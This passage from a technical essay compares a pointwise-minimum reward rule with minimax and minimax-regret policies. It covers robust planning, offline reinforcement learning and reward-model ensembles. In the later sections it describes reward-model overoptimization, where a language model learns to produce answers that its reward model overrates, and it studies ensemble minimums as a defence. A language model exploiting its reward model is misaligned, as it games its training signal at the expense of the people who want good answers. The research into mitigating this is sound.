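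In every round, the "k-of-N" method draws $N$ reward networks at random, scores the current policy under each, and keeps the $k$ networks that give the lowest scores. The policy then shifts some probability, in every state, towards the actions that would have done better under the average of those $k$ reward functions. The method maximises the average return when $k = N$, and approaches the minimax policy for the whole collection of networks when $k = 1$ and $N$ is large.

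This method doesn't have to average the policies. The reward functions in each round are the worst ones for the current policy, so that round's score measures how robust that one policy is. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the best policy in the sequence approaches the optimum, and that a policy drawn at random from the sequence is probably close to it. In the image experiments they used the last policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

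The first of those experiments resembles the A, B, C problem but is larger. The program receives an image of a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise, or it can ask for help and always earn 0.25. After training, it receives pictures of clothes or letters instead. If any of the ten labels might be correct, guessing at random guarantees only 0.1, so the program asks for help under both the minimax policy and the pointwise-minimum rule. If only two labels were possible, choosing between them at random would guarantee 0.5, but the program would still ask for help under the pointwise-minimum rule.

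Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran the method in two ways. In one, the policy had to do well across a whole set of images. In the other, they computed a policy for each image separately. With 1-of-20, the most cautious setting, it asked for help this often:

| Images | One policy for the whole set | A separate policy for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |

The gap illustrates how much it matters where the minimum is taken. When the images are evaluated as a whole set, a reward function is among the worst only if it gives a low total over thousands of images, so high rewards on some images can offset low rewards on others. When they are evaluated separately, the reward player can choose a different function for each image, which amounts to taking a minimum in every state. On familiar digits, even the cautious policies asked for help less than 2% of the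 time and were at least 96.9% accurate.

Lowering $k$ made the policy more cautious only when the networks had enough data. When they had learned from only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, the policy did not ask for help more often at lower $k$, because the networks had not yet learned that help gives a steady reward. In a driving task on a grid, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but on the road itself afterward. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others drove at nearly full speed.

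### What the extra computation costs

The pointwise-minimum rule needs one optimisation. These are the costs that the experiments report for the minimax policy or an approximation to it:

| Problem | Method | Rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with 92 sensor placements | Linear program | 1 | 8,713 seconds |
| Robot with 92 sensor placements | Double oracle | 30 | 18.3 seconds |
| Terrain grid with 25 features | Perturbed leader | 325 | 3,324 seconds |
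| Digits, clothes and letters | k-of-N | 100 | 2,000 trained networks |

With this rule, the robot would assign each cell its highest cost under any sensor placement and run Dijkstra's algorithm once. It would plan as if sensors stood in all 92 positions at once. Planning took at least 90% of the time in the double-oracle runs, so a single Dijkstra run would take roughly half a second.

On the terrain grid, the pointwise-minimum rule would plan only once, but it would first have to find the lowest consistent reward for every state and action. Each of those searches also calls the ordinary solver, so the rule would save less than one would expect from the number of rounds. For the images, it could take the minimum over a single collection of 20 networks, a hundredth as many as k-of-N trained.

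A decision-maker with a short list of candidate rewards can also start from the rule's policy and improve on it. McMahan and colleagues describe a simpler version of their method that includes every candidate reward from the start and adds only policies. If the rule's policy is the first on the list, the guarantee starts at that policy's worst-case value and never falls, because the policy remains available in every later solution. In the A, B, C problem, the guarantee starts at 3, stays there when A is added, and rises to 5 when B is added.

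## When is the pointwise minimum the better choice?

Someone who can compute the minimax policy may still prefer the pointwise-minimum policy. Because the pointwise-minimum rule replaces all the candidate reward functions with a single one, $m$, its policy never needs to randomise, is optimal for $m$ from every starting state, and is still optimal for $m$ if someone recomputes it partway through a run. A minimax policy can lack all three properties, and in some problems the pointwise-minimum rule then guarantees more in practice.

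### If the starting state is uncertain

In Grand-Clément's two-state example, the second state offers a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives −1 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. The minimax policy takes the safe action if the process always starts in that state, but takes the risky action half the time if a coin toss picks the starting state. No policy can do both, so no policy is minimax for every starting distribution.

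Let $q$ be the probability of starting in the second state. When $q$ is at least $1/3$, the minimax policy takes the risky action there with probability $(1-q)/(2q)$:

| $q$ | Probability of the risky action | Minimax value | Worst-case value of the rule's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer needs to know $q$ to find this policy. If they plan for a coin toss but the process always starts in the second state, the policy's worst-case value is $-1/2$. The pointwise-minimum policy always takes the safe action and has a worst-case value of 0 for any $q$, so it does better than the designer's policy if the true $q$ is above $2/3$. In this example, a designer who knows nothing about $q$ and guards against both the worst starting state and the worst reward function would choose the pointwise-minimum policy.

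### Replanning on the second day

In the two-day version of the A, B, C problem, taking A on Monday and B on Tuesday guarantees 10, while the rule takes C twice, which guarantees 6. Suppose an agent takes A on Monday but solves Tuesday's problem afresh on Tuesday morning. Tuesday alone is the original one-day problem, whose minimax policy is to choose between A and B with a fair coin. The agent's expected total is $10 + 5 = 15$ under the first function and $0 + 5 = 5$ under the second, so it guarantees only 5, less than the rule's 6.

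The agent has learned nothing since Monday, and both of its calculations were correct. Its mistake was to forget that Monday's reward was 10 under one function and 0 under the other. If it carries these totals forward, Tuesday's choice looks like this:

| Tuesday's action | Two-day total under the first function | Two-day total under the second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
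| C | 13 | 3 |

B now has the highest worst-case total, and no random choice does better, because no action brings the second function's total above 10. The agent takes B and guarantees 10 again. To do this, it only needs to remember its own actions and keep one running total for each candidate, without observing any rewards. If every candidate is a weighted sum of the same features, a running total for each feature is enough.

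An agent that tosses a coin every day would have avoided the problem, because solving Tuesday afresh gives the coin toss again. But the coin toss isn't always available. If Monday offers only A and C, and Tuesday only B and C, then A followed by B is the only minimax plan. An agent that takes A and then solves Tuesday afresh picks C, since B alone guarantees nothing. Its totals are 13 and 3, so it guarantees only 3, half of what the pointwise-minimum rule guarantees.

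Losing track of the totals does the most damage when the choice repeats forever. An earlier section described a plan that guarantees 50 at $\gamma = 0.9$ by taking whichever action earns reward under the reward function with the lower total so far. If the plan breaks ties by taking A, an agent that resets its totals every morning faces a tie every morning, so it always takes A and guarantees 0, whereas the pointwise-minimum rule guarantees 30. A planner that recomputes its policy from the current state alone makes the same mistake unless the state includes the totals.

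The rule doesn't have this weakness. Rewards already collected add the same constant to the return of every way of continuing, so they can't change which one is best under $m$. But optimising any other single reward function has the same advantage. For example, always maximising the average of the two candidates is just as consistent, but may mean taking A on both days, which guarantees nothing. So consistency is a reason to use a single reward function, but the reason to choose $m$ in particular is still the lower bound.

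### What might have happened

Carrying totals forward restores the guarantee when the only uncertainty is about the reward function, but chance in the environment makes the guarantee harder to restore. In the earlier example, a door leads by a fair coin flip to either a left room that gives 10 under the first function only or a right room that gives 10 under the second only. Suppose that in either room the decision-maker can then take 3 more under both functions, or 8 more under the function that gave 10 and nothing more under the other.

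Taking the 8 in both rooms has an expected return of 9 under both functions, against 8 for taking the 3. But when the decision-maker enters the left room, the totals are 10 and 0. Taking the 8 would bring them to 18 and 0, and taking the 3 would bring them to 13 and 3, so a decision-maker who looks only at these totals takes the 3. They also take the 3 in the right room, so the guaranteed expected return falls to 8, the same as the rule's. To stick with the 8, the decision-maker has to count what they would have earned in the other room.

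This conflicts with consequentialism, the principle that a person should ignore what would have happened in events they know did not occur. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) states that, in general, preferences sensitive to unknown odds must violate either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. A person with a single probability distribution can satisfy both, and so can someone who follows the pointwise-minimum rule, because $m$ leaves nothing unknown about the reward.

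*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses "time consistency" for a narrower condition than dynamic consistency, one that concerns only the best decision rather than the whole ranking of options. The paper compares two games against a bookmaker who picks the probability distribution. If the bookmaker picks before the player moves, updating on new information and solving the problem again is not always optimal. If the bookmaker picks after the player has seen the information, solving again is right. An agent with a fixed but unknown reward function is in the first game, so it should not treat a later decision as a new problem.

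### Consistency and sets of beliefs

Economists have linked consistency to rectangular sets in the study of beliefs. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) consider a person who has a set of probability distributions, values each option by its lowest expected utility, and receives information in stages. They prove that the person's preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the person updates every distribution in it by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set allows one distribution's odds for tomorrow's news to be combined with another's odds for what follows that news. The pointwise-minimum rule lets the reward player combine candidates in the same way.

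They also show a possible drawback of this freedom, using another of Ellsberg's urns. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The chance of drawing blue is between $1/6$ and $1/2$, and the rest of the 60 balls are green. Someone draws a ball and first announces only whether it is green. Before the announcement, a bet on "blue or green" wins with probability exactly $2/3$, while a bet on "red or green" might win with probability only $1/2$, so a cautious player prefers "blue or green".

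If the ball is green, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least $0.4$, but the chance of blue might be only $1/3$, so the player now prefers "red or green". Whatever the announcement, the player then likes "red or green" at least as much as "blue or green", despite having preferred "blue or green" beforehand.

Enlarging the set of distributions until it is rectangular removes the conflict:

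| Bet | Lowest chance of winning, original set | Lowest chance of winning, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The player now prefers "red or green" from the start. But the enlarged set includes distributions in which the chance of red is as high as $5/9$, even though exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in settings like this. The same fault appears when the rule scores the coin toss at 0, because both worst cases combine things that can't be true together.

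They defend enlarging the set by arguing that it can include the effects of reasoning backwards from the last stage to the first, as well as what the person thinks is possible. The smallest rectangular set is the smallest enlargement that allows this reasoning. On that view, someone can use $m$ without believing that it might be the correct reward function, and can accept it in order to plan one step at a time.

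They also criticise how the robust control models of the economists Hansen and Sargent avoid the enlargement. In those models, a person carries out the plan that was best at the start, but later choices can depend on events that never happened. Two people with the same wealth, facing the same prices from now on, may save different amounts because prices would have differed in an event that did not occur. That dependence seems odd for savers, but the better plan in the two-room example required it.

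Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the enlargement as adding members to a panel of experts. Each new expert combines one member's odds for tomorrow's news with other members' opinions about what would follow. A decision-maker who then follows the most pessimistic expert will not regret today's choice when the news arrives. But a larger panel agrees less often. They note that following one expert would also be consistent, but there seems to be no objective way to pick the best.

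Hill (2020) argues that consistency should apply to the contingencies that a decision-maker envisages and plans for, and that the conflict then disappears. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) retains the conflict but extends the idea of rectangularity, which resolves it, beyond models that use sets of probabilities.

### When events turn out well

A minimax policy can also pass up reward after good luck. Suppose a machine pays a prize with an unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the player can then pick up a free coin whether or not they won. In the worst case, the probability is 0 and the player never wins. A policy that leaves the coin only after a win therefore has the same worst-case value as one that always takes it, and both are minimax.

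One remedy is to assume that every possible event has at least a tiny probability under every candidate, find the minimax policy, and let that probability shrink to zero. The resulting policy picks up the coin. This resembles subgame perfection in game theory, which requires sensible play even in parts of a game that the players never reach. Grand-Clément makes the same comparison for policies that are optimal from every starting state.

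Unknown rewards can cause similar waste. Suppose that Monday gives 10 under the first function and 0 under the second, with no choice to make. On Tuesday, one action gives 3 under the first function and 2 under the second, and the other gives 0 and 2. The worst-case total is 2 for both actions, so the minimax criterion allows either, even though one earns 3 less under the first function. The pointwise minimum is 2 for the better action and 0 for the other, so the rule picks the better one. But if the second function gave 0 to both of Tuesday's actions, both minimums would be 0, and the rule would also allow either action.

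### Regret as a different target

So far the comparison has taken worst-case return as the aim. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that it leads to policies that are too cautious, and use minimax regret instead. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best return possible under a candidate, is as small as possible:

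$$\min_\pi \max_i \Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r_i) - J(\pi, r_i)\Big].$$

If this number is $\delta$, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$, whichever candidate is right.

In the one-day A, B, C problem, the best return is 10 under both reward functions. C earns 3 under both, so its largest regret is 7. The coin toss between A and B earns 5 under both, so its largest regret is 5, the lowest possible. Because the two best returns are equal, every policy's largest regret is 10 minus its worst-case return. Minimising regret therefore gives the same policy as maximising the worst-case return, and the pointwise-minimum rule, which picks C, fails by both standards.

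The two standards lead to different policies when one candidate reward function offers much more than the other. Suppose that action X gives 1 under both functions, while Y gives 0 under the first and 100 under the second. The minimax policy and the rule both choose X, giving up a possible 100 to avoid losing 1. X has a regret of 99 under the second function, and Y has a regret of 1 under the first, so the minimax-regret policy chooses Y 99% of the time. Regan and Boutilier find regret more intuitive because it penalizes a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function.

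Minimising regret doesn't help with replanning. In the two-day A, B, C problem, the best possible total is 20 under either function. An agent that takes A on Monday and then minimises regret for Tuesday alone tosses a coin. Its largest regret over the two days is 15, compared with 14 for the pointwise-minimum rule.

Regan and Boutilier tested the criteria in simulations where the program could ask a user questions such as "is this reward at least 5?" They gave each reward its own range, which made the set of reward functions rectangular. The pointwise-minimum rule is exact for such sets, so their results for worst-case planning also apply to the rule.

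In tests on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the best procedure minimised regret and asked about rewards that mattered to the current policy or to the policy that would beat it by the most. It needed fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward, to prove that it had found an optimal policy. The policies it found along the way also lost much less under the true reward function than the worst-case policies did.

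In a larger problem, which involved dividing computing resources between two servers, the regret method queried only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. The worst-case method queried 68% and still did worse. More surprisingly, in the random problems the regret method soon had the higher worst-case return as well, because its queries had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered. These results are good evidence for using regret to choose queries, but weaker evidence about which policy to choose once querying stops, because the two methods no longer had the same information.

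### Preparing two policies instead of one

Sometimes the decision-maker will learn which candidate is right just before acting, but must prepare in advance. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area. An inspection will reveal the layout, but the team can't rehearse a separate plan for each one. The paper studies which $k$ policies to prepare so that, for every candidate, the best of them has low regret.

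In the A, B, C problem, someone who can prepare only one policy, without randomising, should choose C, which has a regret of 7. Someone who can prepare two should choose A and B, which together leave no regret. Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern in six kinds of simulated problem, including machine maintenance and a taxi service. Adding a second policy always gave the largest improvement. In two of the problems, power management and crossing a frozen lake, two policies removed all regret.

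Their candidates often differ in transition probabilities, but the maintenance problems vary only the costs of repair and replacement, which makes them the closest to the problem of unknown rewards. For these problems, a simple shortcut is to compute the optimal policy for each candidate and keep the one whose largest regret is smallest. This found the best single policy at all three problem sizes, but it doesn't always work. In the A, B, C problem, it would return A or B, with a regret of 10, and miss C.

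The policies never randomise and depend only on the current state. Lutz and colleagues exclude memory because a policy that remembers the past could identify the right candidate and then behave like several policies in one. They exclude randomising mainly to make the search easier, and acknowledge that it might help in other problems. Randomising helps in the A, B, C problem, where a coin toss lowers a single policy's regret from 7 to 5.

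### In defence of worst-case return

Regret has a well-known weakness: adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options is best. Suppose that the decision-maker can't randomise, and that the A, B, C problem gains a fourth action, D:

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
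| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 7 | 27 |
| D | 30 | −100 | – | 110 |

Adding D changes the regret-minimising action from C to A, although D is by far the worst choice. D raises the best possible return under the first function to 30, which increases the regret of every action that does badly there. The worst-case returns of A, B and C don't change, so the pointwise-minimum rule chooses C with or without D.

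Minimax regret also does not guarantee a minimum return. If every policy does badly under some candidate, a policy can have almost no regret there and still have a disastrous return. Someone who has to keep a patient alive or a company solvent needs to know the return itself, not how it compares with the best possible return.

Worst-case return is usually easier to compute as well. With a short list of candidate reward functions the difference is small, because the decision-maker can find the best return under each candidate and subtract it in the linear program. But when linear inequalities define the set of reward functions, finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard (Oh and Kim, 2012, *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*), while the minimax policy still needs only a linear program. Planning one step at a time doesn't simplify the regret problem either. Regan and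 Boutilier point out that it would give the adversary too much power by letting it pick a new reward at every stage.

A theorem of Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, which Bastianello and colleagues recount, also gives an argument for the minimum from first principles. It concerns a decision-maker who consults several experts, must be able to rank any two options, and meets two conditions. If all the experts think one option is at least as good as another, the decision-maker agrees. If even one expert thinks an uncertain option is worse than a guaranteed outcome, the decision-maker prefers the guaranteed outcome. Anyone who meets both conditions ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the experts.

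The theorem depends mostly on the preference for certainty, which is a strong assumption. It requires someone to take a certain penny over an option that one expert considers worthless and all the others value at a million pounds. Even if we accept it, the theorem gives little support to the pointwise-minimum rule. If we treat each candidate as an expert, the experts disagree about A and C, so the decision-maker takes C over A. But they all prefer the coin toss to C, so the decision-maker must prefer it too, unless the coin toss is unavailable.

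## How does the rule do on rewards learned from data?

When a designer estimates a reward function from data, the candidates are usually all the functions that fit the data reasonably well. Some caution makes sense here even for a designer who doesn't care about the worst case itself. Suppose that 100 actions all have a true reward of 0, and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, so a planner that picks the action with that estimate will overestimate its reward by that amount. Estimates for rarely tried actions have larger errors, so those actions are more likely to look best by luck.

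The usual remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract more from less certain estimates. A planner can subtract a penalty from each action's reward, as the pointwise-minimum rule does, or from a whole policy's return, as the minimax policy does.

### Two penalties from one set of rewards

Suppose that the reward is $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ known features and $\theta$ is a list of unknown weights. The data give an estimate $\hat\theta$ and a matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much evidence there is about each direction in the space of weights. A standard set of plausible weights is the ellipsoid

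$$\{\theta : (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \hat\theta) \le \beta^2\},$$

where $\beta$ sets its size. Rescaling the features to $x(s,a) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\phi(s,a)$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball. Each plausible reward function then differs from the estimate $\hat r$ by $u^\top x(s,a)$, where $u$ is a vector of length at most $\beta$. For a single state and action, the worst $u$ points directly away from $x(s,a)$, so

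$$m(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \beta\,\|x(s,a)\|.$$

Now consider a policy that makes one decision in a randomly drawn state, so that its visit frequencies $\mu_\pi$ add up to 1. Under the pointwise minimum, its return is

$$J(\pi, m) = J(\pi, \hat r) - \beta \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,\|x(s,a)\|.$$

Under any single candidate, the same $u$ applies to every state and action. The policy's return therefore changes by $u^\top \bar x_\pi$, where $\bar x_\pi = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ is the average feature vector, and the worst case is

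$$W(\pi) = J(\pi, \hat r) - \beta\,\|\bar x_\pi\|.$$

The rule's penalty is $\beta$ times the average length of the vectors, and the minimax criterion's penalty is $\beta$ times the length of the average vector. The minimax penalty is never larger, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The earlier formula for a ball of reward functions is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

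Suppose there are $d$ equally likely states, and the policy's actions in them have feature vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The average length is 1, so the rule's penalty is $\beta$. The average vector has $d$ coordinates of $1/d$ each, so its length is $\sqrt{d \times 1/d^2} = 1/\sqrt d$ and the minimax penalty is $\beta/\sqrt d$. With 100 states, the rule's penalty is ten times the minimax penalty.

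This can change the decision. Suppose each of the 100 states has a safe action with a known reward of 0.5 and an uncertain action with an estimated reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.8$. The lowest reward for the uncertain action is 0.2, so the rule takes the safe action everywhere and earns 0.5. Taking the uncertain action everywhere has a worst-case value of $1 - 0.8/10 = 0.92$, which is the minimax value.

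The saving depends on the angles between the vectors. If they all point the same way, nothing cancels and the two charges are equal. If every pair of vectors has a dot product of $\rho$, the average has length $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/d}$. With $\rho = 1/4$ and $d = 100$ states, this is 0.51, and adding more states can't bring it below 0.5. Vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel completely, as in the A, B, C problem. If A has reward $5 + 5u$ and B has reward $5 - 5u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1, a coin toss between them has an average vector of zero and no charge.

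Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, describe the per-action penalty as choosing separate worst weights for each state. They note that one benefit of this extra caution is a guarantee that holds for every distribution of states. The minimax policy's guarantee holds only for the distribution used in planning. For example, if just one of the 100 states ever comes up, the uncertain action might earn only 0.2 there, less than the safe action would.

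### Separate margins of error

The comparison above uses the same ellipsoid for both methods, but a designer can also choose a set with a different shape. Suppose that 100 rewards are unrelated and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. An ellipsoid that contains the true rewards 95% of the time has a radius of about $11.2\sigma$, because it has to allow for the sum of all 100 squared errors. If the designer uses a separate interval for each reward instead, each interval has to extend only $3.5\sigma$ either side of its estimate for all 100 to contain the true rewards 95% of the time.

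The intervals form a rectangular set, for which the rule is exact. The charges on a policy are then:

| Method | 100 equally likely states | One state |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, with the ellipsoid | $11.2\sigma$ | $11.2\sigma$ |
| Minimax, with the ellipsoid | $1.1\sigma$ | $11.2\sigma$ |
| Either method, with separate intervals | $3.5\sigma$ | $3.5\sigma$ |

Most of the rule's tenfold disadvantage comes from applying it to a set with the wrong shape. A designer using the rule on unrelated rewards should give each reward its own interval.

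Li and colleagues prove a more general result for one-step problems with linear rewards. They compare a family of sets that includes the ellipsoid and a box, applying the minimum to the whole policy in each case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the box gives a guarantee at least as good as that of any other set in the family. For unrelated rewards, their box method is the same as taking a lower confidence bound for each action. They acknowledge the drawback that a box depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the features can change their measure of a problem's difficulty by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$, and the data don't determine which axes are right.

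### Guarantees for learning from records

Much of the theory of pessimism concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. The transition probabilities are usually unknown too, so the penalties must also cover errors in predicting future rewards. These methods therefore differ from the pointwise-minimum rule, but they involve the same choice of where to apply the penalty.

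Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, penalise every state and action. Their method works backwards from the last step and subtracts a multiple of $\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ from each estimated value, where $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}$ and $\Lambda$ adds up the evidence in the records. With $K$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's return falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

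$$dH \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\big],$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. If the records cover the optimal policy $\pi^*$ well, this is at most of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, so four times as many runs halve the bound.

The theorem assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the known features, and that the records come from the process in which the policy will act. It doesn't require the records to cover every policy. The bound depends only on uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, much as the earlier bound on the rule's loss depended only on disagreement along the minimax policy's path. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a factor of about $dH$.

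Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the penalty once, at the starting state. For each policy, they collect all the value functions (predictions of future reward) that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded data. They take the lowest prediction for the starting state, and then choose the policy for which this is highest. In the linear case, with $n$ recorded steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most of order

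$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac dn}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big],$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\pi$ is any policy in the class that the method searches, and the expectation averages over that policy's visits. The theorem assumes that linear functions can represent the value of every such policy and that a Bellman update of a linear function is still linear.

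The multiplier contains $\sqrt d$ where that of Jin and colleagues contains $d$, so the method needs about $1/d$ as much data for the same guarantee if there are only a few actions. An early version of the proof contained a mistake, and fixing it for deterministic policies would have added a factor that depends on the number of actions. Xie and colleagues avoided this by switching to randomised policies.

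The method also requires a search over all policies, which is impractical. A practical version exists, but its guarantee improves more slowly. Halving the bound takes 8 times as much data in the linear case and 32 times as much in general.

Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this saving of a factor of $\sqrt d$ to keeping the value function linear. Subtracting a penalty from each action's value makes the function more complicated, and a more complicated function needs a wider margin of error. They avoid this by adjusting the weights instead. The cancellation described above does not explain the saving, because the bound of Xie and colleagues still contains an average of lengths.

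Their bound contains the length of the average feature vector at each step, so it also shrinks when feature vectors cancel. They assume a fixed starting state and linear functions that stay linear under a Bellman update. Their method solves a series of convex programs, and they prove that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues obtain the same improvement for the method of Xie and colleagues when there is only one step.

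| Source | Where the penalty applies | Multiplier | What it multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Each state and action | $dH$ | Average of lengths |
| Xie and colleagues | Whole policy | $\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Average of lengths |
| Zanette and colleagues | Whole policy | $\sqrt d$ | Length of the average |

The table compares proven bounds, and a method can perform much better than its bound. The three theorems also scale rewards and count data differently. The derivation for the ellipsoid is firmer evidence because it gives exact values for the same set.

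### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either of them a score. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_2) - r(y_1))}}.$$

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, estimate linear rewards from $n$ such comparisons and build an ellipsoid around the estimate. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case value over the ellipsoid. With high probability, its shortfall in a one-step problem is at most of order

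$$\frac1\kappa \sqrt{\frac dn}\;\Big\|\mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))] - v\Big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $v$ is a reference vector that the designer chooses. The vector inside the bars is an average over states, so this is a penalty on the whole policy. The result assumes that the features are known, that people choose as the model says, and that the comparisons give enough evidence about the optimal policy's average features. Under these conditions, no method can improve on the dependence on $d$ and $n$.

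The number $\kappa$ can be very small. It equals $1/(2 + e^M + e^{-M})$ if rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$, so raising $M$ from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 30 times larger. If one answer is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

Zhu and colleagues also show that some pessimism is necessary. They construct a problem with four actions in which a planner that optimizes the most likely reward function loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

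The method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, which have no fixed list of features. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the common practice of penalising a language model for moving away from its initial policy serves a similar purpose. Later work has also combined comparisons with the method of Xie and colleagues. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses that method as part of its own for learning from recorded preferences.

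### The lowest of five reward models

Developers of language models commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. As training continues, the score keeps rising but the quality of the answers may start to fall, because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimization. One way to address it is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. This is the pointwise-minimum rule, with prompts as states, answers as actions and reward models as candidates.

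Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the idea with five reward models. In the main experiments, these had 44 million parameters each and differed only in their random seeds. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters. A larger model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, labelling 46,000 pairs of answers and later judging the results. The researchers used the labels both clean and with 25% flipped to imitate human disagreement.

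The researchers first used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest score is kept, with $n$ up to 12,500. They combined the five reward models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for variance. All three methods improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, so much of the gain seems to come from having five models. Of the three methods, only the average still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

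They then trained the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Using the lowest score as the reward reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for leaving the initial policy, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers considerably worse.

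Coste and colleagues reason that the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. That model can differ from answer to answer, so the condition is easy to meet if the models' errors are independent. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of greatly overrating any given answer. With independent errors, all five will overrate about one answer in 100,000, and a sample of 12,500 answers will probably contain no such answer. If the models always make the same mistakes, the sample will contain about 1,250.

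In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues examined how far reward models share their mistakes. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing summaries that are faithful to a news article.

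The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On Reddit summaries, for example, the largest models agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they disagreed about new answers. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, including when they were wrong.

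Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and that ensembles with different pretraining did best. But taking the lowest score did worse overall than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. The rule did better in Coste and colleagues' experiment, but they flipped labels at random, which may have favoured the minimum, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used people's actual preferences. Both experiments used reward models that are small by current standards. Neither compared the rule with a minimum over whole policies, so they don't measure how much performance is lost by taking the minimum in the wrong place.

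### A separate zero point for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding a constant $C(x)$ to a model's scores for every answer to prompt $x$ therefore changes none of its predictions, so comparisons can't determine the constant. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if different models have different constants, the minimum and the median of their scores become meaningless.

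Suppose that two models score a useful answer and a padded one:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | Model 2, plus 6 | New lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Padded | 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 3 |

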